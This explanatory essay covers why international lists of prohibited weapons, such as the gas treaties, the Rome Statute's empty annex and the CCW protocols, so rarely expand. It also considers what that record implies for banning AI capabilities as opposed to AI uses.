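# Why lists of prohibited weapons stall, and what that means for banning AI capabilities

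## What is a prohibition list, and how else can law ban a weapon?

The international law of weapons consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit what states may use, make, keep or sell for war. Modern weapons treaties began in 1868, when a group of mostly European governments renounced small explosive bullets. States have used the same method ever since, describing a weapon and agreeing to do without it. A text that works this way is a prohibition list, which bans only the things it names or describes. Some lists are a single document, and others have grown as states added one short treaty after another.

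Most of the weapons that governments have proposed for such lists were never added to one. That record now matters for artificial intelligence too, because scientists, campaigners and some governments want to restrict it in a similar way, with "red lines" that no developer or user may cross. Whether a list would suit AI depends partly on what other legal methods can do. Poison gas is the best weapon for comparing the methods, because governments tried nearly every one on it between 1899 and 1993.

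### What a list catches and what it misses

Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that the delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 adopted a ban on poison and poisoned weapons without discussion, as a matter of old custom. They then argued at length over a separate declaration on "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", products of modern chemistry that no army had yet used. The American naval delegate objected that an untested weapon might one day prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign, and Britain followed suit.

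The other states accepted a narrow entry. Its text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covers only "projectiles the sole object of which" is to spread such gases, and it bound its parties only in wars among themselves. In April 1915, outside Ypres in Belgium, German troops released a cloud of chlorine from cylinders over the Allied trenches, without firing a projectile. The old ban on poison still stood, but as Zanders shows, people had come to associate "poison" with a primitive past and "gas" with industrial progress, so they did not see the new weapon as poison.

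Better drafting would have closed that gap, but any description leaves some weapons out, and engineers do not design with treaty categories in mind. The British campaign group Article 36 made this point to diplomats in *Science, technology and weaponization* (2017), warning that weapons built with nanomaterials might poison or blind people without fitting the wording of the treaties against poisoning and blinding.

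With a prohibition list, a government knows exactly what it is giving up, and a military lawyer can check a weapon against the description. One treaty, for example, bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect, a property any hospital could check. Diplomats find such narrow promises easier to accept than broad ones, and Zagel notes in *Researching the International Weapons Law* that treaties on conventional arms usually govern only specific categories. States rely on general principles for weapons outside those categories.

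### General rules

A general rule states a prohibition as a principle that applies to every weapon without naming any. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) describes these principles as a form of "standing consent", meaning that states agreed to them once and need not agree again when somebody invents a new weapon. This is their great advantage over a list, but the same generality makes them vague.

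The rule against unnecessary suffering forbids weapons that injure people more than is needed to put them out of the fight. Almost all governments accept the rule, but they have never settled what it means. A declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering, which suggests that the designer's intention matters. The English translation of the 1899 Hague rules used "of a nature to cause", which suggests that the weapon's effects matter. The 1907 translation went back to "calculated", and a 1977 treaty returned to "of a nature". Watts notes that the official French text of the Hague rules stayed the same throughout.

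In 1997 the ICRC tried to use medical criteria, rather than argument, to decide which weapons cause unnecessary suffering. Its project proposed four criteria, and a weapon had to meet only one to qualify. One was a death rate above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital. Governments objected that the figures came from Red Cross hospitals, whose patients were mostly civilians without the first aid that soldiers receive. By 2001 the ICRC had dropped the project.

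A second general rule forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an army cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects it cannot contain. States codified this rule in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Watts reports that lawyers cite as examples unguided missiles such as the Scud, and biological agents that spread from person to person. There is much less agreement about other weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in themselves.

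The Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, underlies both rules. Under a modern version in the preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause blocks the argument that anything not banned by treaty is allowed. Lawyers disagree about whether it can do more, and in particular whether public revulsion alone could make a weapon illegal.

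In practice each state applies these rules to its own arsenal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges every party to determine whether a new weapon would break the law. No outside body rules on the answer. A government that has spent years developing a weapon is an indulgent judge of it, and the rule is elastic enough to help. After the First World War the defenders of gas argued that it was a humane weapon, and The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an essay on Zanders's website, gives the figures they relied on: of 180,983 British soldiers officially counted as gassed, 6,062 died, or 3.3 per cent. Bullets and shells killed a far larger share of those they hit. Opponents answered with the agony of individual victims and the civilians caught in drifting clouds. Both sides were appealing to the same principle. (Documents declassified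 later revealed that the official count had left out whole categories of victims.)

### Bans by purpose

Gas was also hard to ban because it was dual-use, with civilian as well as military applications. Chlorine and phosgene, both used on the Western Front, are ordinary industrial chemicals. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, according to The Trench, an expert subcommittee concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, and that the only workable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities. The American delegation overrode its own experts to secure a ban on use. Delegates at Geneva in 1925 wanted to control the trade in military chemicals, but they could not find a way to tell them from toxic commercial ones because the compounds were the same.

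According to a slide presentation from The Trench (2015), a commission preparing a general disarmament treaty in 1932 wanted its definition of chemical weapons to cover all toxic chemicals, present and future. It therefore defined the weapons by their intended use rather than by toxicity or chemical composition. This approach, called the general-purpose criterion, now underlies two treaties.

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine, protection against chemical attack or domestic riot control. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, which inspectors can check. A few grams of nerve agent could be for testing gas masks, but a hundred tonnes could not. The treaty also lists some chemicals in schedules, which guide inspections but don't limit the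 ban. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban the same way. It covers any agent or toxin in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purposes.

A definition of this sort can cover weapons invented after it was written. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue that the Biological Weapons Convention already covers gene drives and pathogens designed with AI, which its drafters had never heard of, because these are still biological agents and the convention bans their hostile use. They also acknowledge that parties can rarely prove intent and often disagree about what the definition includes. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and Denmark and the Netherlands responded that the convention did not cover insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council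 that it had evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, and other governments dismissed the charge as disinformation. Negotiations on a verification system had collapsed in 2001.

Bijl and colleagues propose scoring laboratories on things an auditor can see, such as unjustified stocks of dangerous agents, missing safety committees or a refusal of outside review, instead of trying to prove intent. The worst scores could justify an investigation. Bijl and colleagues concede that states may not agree on what counts as "sufficient oversight". This is a serious problem because states could end up arguing over thresholds as they have over intent.

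### Which acts a ban covers

Treaties differ in how they identify a weapon and in which acts they forbid. A state that promises only not to use a weapon can still develop, build, store and sell it. The gas treaties changed in both respects.

| Treaty | What it covers | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gas | Use, in wars among the parties |
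| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, similar liquids, materials or devices, and bacteriological methods | Use, in wars among the parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any toxic chemical or precursor without a permitted purpose | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use |

The 1925 protocol was in effect a contract. Zanders explains that if one party used gas, its victim could respond with gas, and many governments said so when they joined. A government could therefore sign the protocol and keep a large stock of gas without contradiction, as several powers did.

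A ban on use nonetheless had to come first. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the negotiators of 1925 learned that without a worldwide ban on use, they had no legal basis for restricting any other activity involving the weapon. Smaller countries also objected to banning only trade, because industrial powers could go on making gas at home while states without a chemical industry would lose their only means of retaliating.

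Later treaties ban different combinations of these acts. The biological convention forbids making, keeping and transferring the weapons, and leaves the explicit ban on use to the 1925 protocol. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers bans use and transfer but, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) points out, not development or stockpiling. The choice affects how anyone could detect a breach, since using a weapon leaves casualties and witnesses, while production can go on unseen in a factory that also makes dyes.

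### From proposal to binding rule

A new treaty entry starts as one government's proposal. States must then agree on a mandate, which sets what a negotiating body may discuss and whether it may draft a treaty. Negotiators settle the wording and a conference adopts it, which finalizes the text but does not bind any government. Each government must then ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, usually after approval at home. The treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it.

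A text can fail at any of these stages. All five powers at the Washington conference signed the 1922 treaty banning gas, but it also restricted submarines. France disliked those restrictions and never ratified the treaty, so it never took effect. Three years later, the United States proposed controls on gas at a conference on the arms trade. The delegates moved the controls into a separate one-page protocol and added bacteriological warfare at Poland's request. The conference finished on 17 June 1925, and the document, now known as the Geneva Protocol, entered into general force in February 1928.

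Which weapons a treaty bans depends largely on the rules for adopting and amending it. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision by objecting. An opt-in amendment binds only the states that ratify or accept it. An opt-out amendment binds every party except those that object in time. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, of which ten want to add a weapon to its list, five are opposed, and 85 will not file any paperwork. Under consensus, any of the five can block the addition. If the parties can adopt it by majority vote, it binds ten states under opt-in and 95 under opt-out.

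The CCW, now the main treaty for banning conventional weapons by type, combines consensus with opt-in. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*, it came about because the major powers kept such bans out of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and the negotiations moved elsewhere. The main convention, concluded in 1980, contains procedure and general principles, and each annexed protocol deals with one type of weapon. The five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

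Any party may propose another protocol. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. The convention states only that the conference "may agree" on a protocol, but in practice this has long meant agreement by consensus. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only states that accept it. An opponent can therefore block the protocol at the conference, or let it pass and never join.

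This design makes the convention easy to join, because a state need accept only two of the protocols. It also means that different parties are bound by different protocols, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs shows in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on unexploded munitions. States strengthened the protocol on mines in 1996, but a few remain bound only by the original version, so two sets of rules on the same weapon are in force at once.

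### Banning a capability and banning a use

The difference between a capability and a use is also important for artificial intelligence. An AI capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An AI use is a purpose to which someone puts the system. Weapons law has always had to deal with the same difference. Chlorine can choke people, but it also disinfects drinking water, so a ban on the capability would be a ban on chlorine. The 1925 protocol banned the use of chlorine as a weapon and left the chemical in the factories, where any government could turn it back into a weapon within weeks.

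The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two ideas. It defines a toxic chemical by capability, as anything whose chemical action on living processes "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm", and then classifies these chemicals as weapons according to their purpose. In software, for example, a rule that nobody may use AI to break into a hospital's computers would ban a use. It would leave the tools legal, and it could be enforced only after an attack, if someone could trace the attacker. A rule that nobody may build a system able to find and exploit software flaws on its own would ban a capability. That rule would apply before any harm occurred, but it would also deny the system to people who repair such flaws, and somebody would have to measure what the system can do.

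Existing treaties cover some uses of AI. If Bijl and colleagues are right, a government that used an AI system to design a pathogen for hostile ends would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, because the pathogen would be a biological agent like any other. The convention has no clause on AI systems that could help design such an agent but have not yet been used to do so.

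## Why is the International Criminal Court's annex of banned weapons still empty?

Article 8(2)(b)(xx) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use inherently cruel or indiscriminate weapons, but only if states have listed those weapons in an annex to the treaty. States have never adopted an annex, so the court cannot yet try anyone under this clause. The court tries individuals rather than states, so with an annex in place the clause could send a soldier or a defence minister to prison.

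### What the clause requires

The clause begins with the word "employing", so a prosecutor could charge someone with using a weapon but not with designing, building or storing it. It also applies only in wars between states. Article 8 has a separate list of crimes for civil wars, and that list has no equivalent clause.

The weapons must be "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" or "inherently indiscriminate", and their use must violate the law of armed conflict. Those two general rules already bind states. If the drafters had stopped there, judges would have decided which weapons broke the rules. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, an earlier court, had roughly that power, since its statute covered poisonous weapons and any others "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". According to *Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment* (2010), a background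 note for the court's first review conference, that wording could arguably have applied to nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The tribunal never prosecuted anyone under it.

A proviso in the Rome Statute requires the weapons to be both "the subject of a comprehensive prohibition" and listed in the annex, which states can create only by amending the Statute. Even a worldwide treaty against a weapon would not make its use a crime under this clause until the parties to the Statute also amended it.

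The statute does not define "comprehensive prohibition", which could mean a ban on making and keeping a weapon as well as using it, or a ban that nearly every state has accepted. Mexico took the phrase to require a treaty. Its position paper appears in the *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009) of the Assembly of States Parties, the regular meeting of the court's member states. A paper on the website of the Coalition for the ICC, a network of campaign groups, argues that nuclear weapons have met the condition since January 2021, when the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and a government that takes "comprehensive" to mean near-universal would reject the argument.

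### The bargain of 1998

Earlier drafts of the Rome Statute banned chemical and biological weapons directly, and also had an open-ended ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Judges might one day have applied the open-ended ban to nuclear weapons. To prevent that, and to keep the nuclear powers in the negotiations, delegates limited it to weapons listed in a future annex. Some other delegations then apparently objected that if the statute spared the weapons of rich countries, it should not condemn chemical and biological weapons, which poorer countries were more likely to have. The conference dropped the direct ban as well. This account comes from Alex Whiting, a former prosecution coordinator at the court, and is quoted in Kevin Jon Heller's *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Opinio Juris, 2015).

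Three kinds of weapon remained, all from old texts: poison, "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and bullets that expand in the body. Jordan's delegate said in Rome that he would find it hard to explain why the treaty banned expanding bullets but not nuclear weapons or "laser guns".

The annex made this outcome easier to accept. Governments that wanted to criminalise nuclear weapons could regard the question as open, while nuclear-armed governments knew that no weapon could be added to the annex without new negotiations. Neither side gave up its reading of the law. When France ratified the statute, it declared that the article on war crimes dealt "solely" with conventional weapons. New Zealand and Sweden made opposing declarations, citing the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. The concession brought in only some nuclear-armed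 states, with France and Britain joining the court while the United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the bargain removed. Whiting, following the international lawyer Dapo Akande, argues that the clause on gases plainly covers most chemical weapons, and that judges should apply clear words without guessing at the intentions of 120 governments. Heller replies that those intentions are known, because states tried to criminalise chemical and biological weapons and failed. Heller also warns that nuclear powers would be less likely to join a court whose judges read banned weapons back into the text, since those judges could reason that radiation "poisons" people too. Both accept that gassing civilians is a war crime under other clauses, so the dispute concerns gas used against soldiers. Heller's reading would leave the clause on gases covering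 very little, which counts against it. The gap is clearer for biological weapons, because the drafters took the clause from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 but left out its words on bacteriological warfare.

### How Article 121 works

Article 121, which sets the procedure for amending the statute, barred amendments for the first seven years, until July 2009. Since then any party has been able to propose one. The UN Secretary-General circulates the text, and at least three months later the Assembly decides by simple majority whether to take it up. The Assembly then tries to adopt the text by consensus, but if it cannot, a two-thirds majority of all the parties is enough. With 125 parties, roughly the present number, that means 84 votes. A single state therefore cannot block an amendment the way it could under the CCW's consensus practice.

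An adopted amendment then takes effect in one of two ways. Under paragraph 4, the normal rule, it enters into force for every party once seven-eighths have ratified it, and a party that objects may leave the court. With 125 parties, 110 would have to ratify, so sixteen could block an amendment by not ratifying it. One amendment has been awaiting ratification under this rule since November 2015. It would delete Article 124, which lets a new member keep its nationals and territory outside the court's war crimes jurisdiction for seven years. Only 27 states have ratified the amendment, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute*, and it is not in force.

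Paragraph 5 applies to amendments to Articles 5 to 8, which define the crimes. A new crime takes effect only for states that accept it, one year after each state does so. If a party has not accepted it, the court may not try the crime when that party's nationals commit it or when it happens on that party's territory.

It is unclear which paragraph of Article 121 would govern the annex. Listing a weapon there would make its use a crime under Article 8, but on its face an annex is not an amendment to Article 8. If paragraph 4 applied, the annex would have no effect until seven-eighths of the parties had ratified it, and would then bind even the parties that objected.

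In February 2009, Belgium circulated informal proposals that included a draft annex. By October it had turned the annex into a set of separate new crimes for Article 8, "in order to make sure" that paragraph 5 applied. This left the annex without a purpose, because adding a weapon to it takes at least as many votes as writing a new crime and also requires a comprehensive prohibition of the weapon. Mexico likewise proposed a separate crime of using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, because the annex would have required a treaty ban that did not then exist.

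### What states added instead

Belgium's October package had three parts. The first extended the three existing weapons crimes to civil wars and had nineteen sponsors. The second covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, and the third covered undetectable fragments and blinding lasers. These two had fourteen sponsors each. Belgium had already removed the CCW protocols on mines and incendiary weapons after comments from other governments, and it left out cluster munitions because the treaty against them was not yet in force.

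In November 2009 delegates agreed to send only proposals with very broad support to the 2010 review conference in Kampala, Uganda. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on the Review Conference* (2009) records a general view that the second and third parts were "not mature enough". Some delegates pointed out that banning a weapon is different from punishing the people who use it. Belgium withdrew both parts from the conference agenda. Delegates who opposed Mexico's nuclear proposal argued that the 1996 opinion had left room for nuclear use in extreme self-defence, and that the new crime might discourage states from joining the court.

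The Kampala conference adopted the extension to civil wars in June 2010, though even these century-old entries needed adjustment. Police sometimes choose expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander, so the preamble limits the crime to using them "to uselessly aggravate suffering". The Czech Republic and New Zealand still attached declarations exempting law enforcement. *Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment*, written shortly before the conference, described the gain as largely symbolic because these weapons rarely appear in modern wars. Belgium had withdrawn its proposals on mines and lasers, which were of more recent concern.

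Belgium later redrafted those proposals. The early versions defined each crime as using a weapon "as defined by and in violation of" a treaty. Belgium came to see a flaw in this wording, which the Assembly of States Parties' *Informal compilation of proposals to amend the Rome Statute* (2015) explains. If a state accepted the amendment without having joined the treaty, its soldiers could not act "in violation of" that treaty, so they could not commit the new crime. By 2017 the drafts described each weapon directly and no longer covered chemical weapons, only biological weapons, mines, fragments and lasers.

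The working group discussed the four proposed crimes at seven meetings in 2017. Most delegations that spoke supported them, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017). A few doubted that using these weapons was already a crime under customary law, and some thought the statute should contain only such crimes. Others wanted to preserve the balance states had struck in Rome, or feared that extra crimes would discourage states from joining. Supporters answered that a new member could ratify the original statute alone. In June the chair declined to send the text to the UN Secretary-General because there was no consensus. Belgium sent it itself in August, in time to meet the three-month notice requirement.

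In December, the opponents let the amendments on three of the four weapons go through. An addendum, also titled Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017), notes that some delegations still had doubts but would not oppose consensus, and that one dissociated itself from the result without blocking it. The proposal on mines stayed on the agenda. Treaty membership cannot explain why mines were left out, because in November 2014 the landmine treaty had 162 parties, against 113 for the protocol on undetectable fragments and 103 for the one on blinding lasers. A likelier explanation is that some armies still wanted mines, whereas few had any use for the other two weapons.

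The court's Assembly of States Parties adopted the three new crimes by consensus on 14 December 2017. They apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Assembly's *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017) allows each state to accept all of them or only some. The amendments first entered into force in April 2020, for Luxembourg.

Few states have accepted the amendments to Article 8 of the Rome Statute. The figures below come from four pages, each titled *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*: one in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl) for the 2010 amendment, one from the United Nations for fragments, and two on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site that carries Red Cross treaty data, for biological weapons and lasers.

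| Weapon | Rome Statute in 1998 | Change since | States that have accepted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, gases, expanding bullets | Crime in wars between states | Extended to civil wars, 2010 | 49 (May 2026) |
| Biological and toxin weapons | No specific crime | New crime, 2017 | 30 (July 2026) |
| Blinding lasers | No specific crime | New crime, 2017 | 28 (July 2026) |
| Undetectable fragments | No specific crime | New crime, 2017 | 25 (March 2026) |
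| Anti-personnel mines | No specific crime | Belgian proposal, not adopted | None |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific crime | Mexican proposal, not adopted | None |

Neither France nor Britain, the court's two nuclear-armed members, had accepted the 2010 amendment or the one on fragments by those dates. Ratifications are rising slowly. In November 2024, 46 states had ratified the 2010 amendment, and between 20 and 22 had ratified each of the 2017 amendments (Assembly of States Parties, *Report of the Working Group on Amendments*, 2024).

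At a meeting that September, Belgium and Mexico had briefly presented their remaining proposals again. These were now competing for attention with newer ones, including Vanuatu's proposal for a crime of ecocide, or severe damage to the environment. The Assembly's latest session opened on 30 November 2026. According to the International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), it moved from New York to The Hague because American sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away. Delegations were already citing outside pressure on the court in 2017 as a reason not to amend the statute.

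### Why the majority did not vote

The court's rules let supporters of a new weapons crime call a vote and win it with a two-thirds majority. In 2017 they instead negotiated until nobody objected, and left out mines. Some of the delegations that insisted on consensus said they did so regardless of what they thought of the proposals. Several delegations were still calling consensus the only acceptable basis for a decision in 2025, at a meeting held a few days before the Assembly's July special session on the crime of aggression, or waging illegal war (Assembly of States Parties, 2025). The American Society of International Law reports that the session did not adopt the proposed amendment and postponed it to another special session in 2029.

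The opt-in rule helps to explain this restraint. If supporters outvoted the objectors, the new crime would bind only the supporters, and would not apply to the objectors' soldiers or on the objectors' territory. To win, the supporters would need 84 votes, with every absent delegation counting against them, and they would quarrel with governments whose money and cooperation the court needs. They lose little by waiting, since any state can already punish its own soldiers for using these weapons.

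A state can decline to accept an amendment that adds a war crime to the court's statute, but a government that wants to keep a weapon still has reason to resist the amendment early. This is partly because adding a crime to the statute can be a step towards making it a crime under customary law, which binds states whether or not they accepted the amendment (Akande 2018, *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes*). The UN Security Council can also refer a conflict to the court when the country concerned has never joined, and Akande thinks it uncertain how far the opt-in rule would protect anyone in that case.

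A handful of states held an informal veto. A determined two-thirds majority could have outvoted them, but it had little reason to try because an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

### Whom the new crimes cover

The court can normally try a soldier who commits one of the original war crimes on a member state's territory, even if the soldier's own country never joined. Paragraph 5 removes this jurisdiction over crimes added by amendment when the soldier comes from a member state that has not accepted the amendment. The court could not try a soldier from such a state for using a blinding laser, even inside a country that had accepted the ban.

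The text of paragraph 5 mentions only member states. In both 2010 and 2017, the parties stated in the preamble of the amending resolution that they understood the same exclusion to protect states outside the court. If that statement has legal effect, the crime of using undetectable fragments covers wars among 25 countries, twenty of them European, and civil wars inside them.

Heller argues in *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* (Opinio Juris) that the preamble sentence has no legal effect, because judges must apply the statute, and nothing in it excludes outsiders from these crimes. When the parties wanted to exclude outsiders from the crime of aggression, they wrote the exclusion into an article, which would have been pointless if a preamble were enough. Heller also finds the result of applying the sentence absurd. Russia is not a member, yet the court could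 try a Russian soldier for using poison gas in Georgia but not for using ricin there.

Heller admits some sympathy for the opposing argument. The law of treaties counts a preamble as part of a text's context, and this one states plainly what the governments meant. In the earlier dispute over chemical weapons, Heller insisted that the drafters' intentions should prevail over the literal wording. Here, Heller's case rests partly on expecting the judges to prefer the wording.

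Akande calls the sentence's legal effect contentious but sees a practical use for it. Officials normally have immunity from foreign courts for what they do on duty, and the best-established exception is for crimes under customary law. If using a weapon is not such a crime, a member state that arrested a foreign officer for it could be breaking the law. Excluding outsiders avoids the problem, but it means different rules apply to different people on the same battlefield. Heller agrees about the practical benefit.

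No judge has yet had to resolve this disagreement, but it now matters in Ukraine, which accepted the amendment on undetectable fragments in October 2024. The amendment took effect there a year later. If a Russian soldier used there a weapon that wounds with undetectable fragments, the court would have jurisdiction under Heller's reading but not under the one in the preamble.

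## Why do states so rarely agree to ban a weapon by name?

Earlier treaties had already banned all three weapons whose use the court's members made a crime in 2017. Two of those bans, on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, came from the CCW. In the 46 years since that convention was concluded, its parties have not agreed to ban any other type of weapon outright. They have considered many others, but most of those proposals led only to limits on how armies may use a weapon or to no agreement.

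### The CCW's record since the 1970s

Government experts in the 1970s discussed napalm, landmines, high-velocity bullets, fuel-air explosives, lasers, cluster warheads and flechettes (small darts that a shell scatters in large numbers). The 1980 conference produced three protocols. The ban on undetectable fragments is one sentence long, and Watts found no record of serious disagreement over it. States also agreed easily to the protocol on mines, because its rules on marking and recording minefields came largely from existing military doctrine.

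Incendiary weapons were harder to ban. Britain had proposed a ban at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, reportedly with the support of every state there, but the conference collapsed. By the early 1970s many governments wanted a ban again, especially on napalm. But the 1980 protocol only restricts the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, so an army may still use them against enemy soldiers elsewhere.

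The parties returned to mines at a review conference in Vienna in 1995. Only fourteen states supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off, and the conference adopted the protocol on blinding lasers but reached no agreement on mines. In May 1996 the parties settled on stricter rules. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable with ordinary clearance equipment, but armies could keep using undetectable ones during a grace period that might last more than a decade. Goldblat judged in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that the changes could not significantly reduce casualties.

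Between 1997 and 2001 the parties discussed small-calibre bullets but refused to put them on the agenda of the next review conference. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions but rejected a proposal to stop armies firing cluster munitions at military targets in populated areas. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters many smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground for years. Talks on anti-vehicle mines ended without a protocol in November 2006. At the same conference 26 states asked for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions and did not get one.

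In 2011 the United States led the last attempt to regulate cluster munitions through a CCW protocol. By then many countries had joined a separate treaty that banned the weapons completely, and fifty states opposed the American proposal and defeated it. The consensus requirement usually protects states that own a weapon, but here supporters of a stricter rule used it to block the proposal.

### How much a veto costs

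The consensus rule is older than the convention. Watts reports that the rules of a 1974 expert meeting in Lucerne forbade voting and provided only for noting differing opinions. Several governments, including the United States, would not have taken part on other terms.

Consensus is hard to reach even when each government is very likely to agree. If each of 128 parties, roughly the convention's present membership, independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, 43 parties would have to object to defeat the proposal. On average only one or two would, so it would almost certainly pass. If the chance of objecting rises to 5 per cent, consensus succeeds about once in 700 attempts, while the two-thirds vote still almost certainly passes.

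Real governments do not decide independently. Allies consult each other, and countries that own the same weapon object for the same reasons. When objections come in groups, it is more likely that nobody objects, so the chance of consensus is higher than 28 per cent. In the extreme case, where all 128 governments follow one leader who has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of consensus is 99 per cent.

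Other simplifications make the calculation too optimistic. It assumes that every country is equally likely to object, but a country with a large stock of cluster munitions is far more likely to oppose a ban on them than a country with none. If only five countries cared about a weapon, and each independently had a 50% chance of objecting, a proposed ban would have a 1 in 32 chance of reaching consensus.

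The calculation also leaves out bargaining. A government that dislikes a draft says so early, and the others weaken the draft until it stops objecting. This process produced the 1996 mines protocol. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the consensus rule reduces any CCW agreement to the minimum that every state can accept. A two-thirds vote would allow stronger texts, but they would still not bind the states that were outvoted.

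### Why governments object

The most common reason is that armed forces want the weapon. Submarines are the clearest case, because public opinion was overwhelmingly against their unrestricted use. The American delegation to the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints on submarines and 4,000 in favour of their free use. In 1936 the naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before getting the ship's crew and passengers to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. No major naval power kept to this in the Second World War. Armies also kept incendiary weapons despite campaigns against them, because a flamethrower can reach soldiers inside a bunker or a cave, which few other weapons can do.

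Some governments accept a ban in principle and then dispute what it covers. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets covered projectiles under 400 grams. Armies later adopted exploding machine-gun rounds far below that weight, and justified them as weapons against vehicles rather than people. At the CCW talks on bullets, some delegates proposed an international facility to measure the wounds that different bullets cause. That might have replaced argument with data, but the other states rejected it. White phosphorus burns people, but it falls outside the usual definition of an incendiary weapon because its main purpose is to make smoke.

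States that do not own a weapon would lose little from a ban, but they have little reason to work for one. Proposals in the early 1970s to ban flechettes reportedly failed because so few armies used them. The United States was the only country that admitted having any, and it wanted to keep them. It phased them out by the 1980s without a treaty. Indifference also kept countries out of the CCW. Goldblat points out that only 57 states had ratified it by the end of 1995, and that Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Somalia, all heavily mined, were not among them.

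Armies also worry that a ban will cover equipment they regard as harmless. Tanks carry laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target by bouncing a beam off it. McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, notes that many can permanently damage the eye, and that the manual for the main American tank prohibited aiming one at people and listed it as dangerous out to 8,000 metres. A ban on every laser able to blind would have covered the tank's rangefinder. This was one reason governments rejected a Swedish proposal on blinding lasers in the 1970s.

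Verification is a smaller obstacle in the CCW, where most rules concern use, than in treaties that forbid making or storing a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth explain that verification is difficult because the access that would reassure a rival may also reveal a country's weaknesses. In negotiations over the 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspection. The United States refused because inspectors would also have gained access to its non-nuclear equipment. The two governments agreed that each would rely on its own observation.

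### Two accounts of which weapons can be banned

Researchers have tried to work out which weapons attract the fewest of these objections. Watts, a law professor and US Army reservist, proposed six criteria. The most important is effectiveness. States rarely give up a weapon that helps to win wars or reaches enemies whom other weapons cannot reach. They also resist bans on weapons that many armies have already deployed, and on those whose wounds military hospitals can treat by normal methods. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the existing military or social order, have nearly always reached the battlefield despite efforts to stop them. Notoriety, or public disgust, helps a ban, while novelty has sometimes helped and sometimes hindered one.

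Scharre and Lamberth use two broader measures, desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a restriction depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians and its effect on stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can see that others are obeying, and how many states must take part.

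Watts mainly asks whether states will accept a legal rule, while Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states hold back, with or without one. For example, no treaty required Germany to withdraw its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, but it did so after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing captured soldiers who carried one.

The CCW's easiest case and its hardest make a useful test. The table applies Watts's criteria to them.

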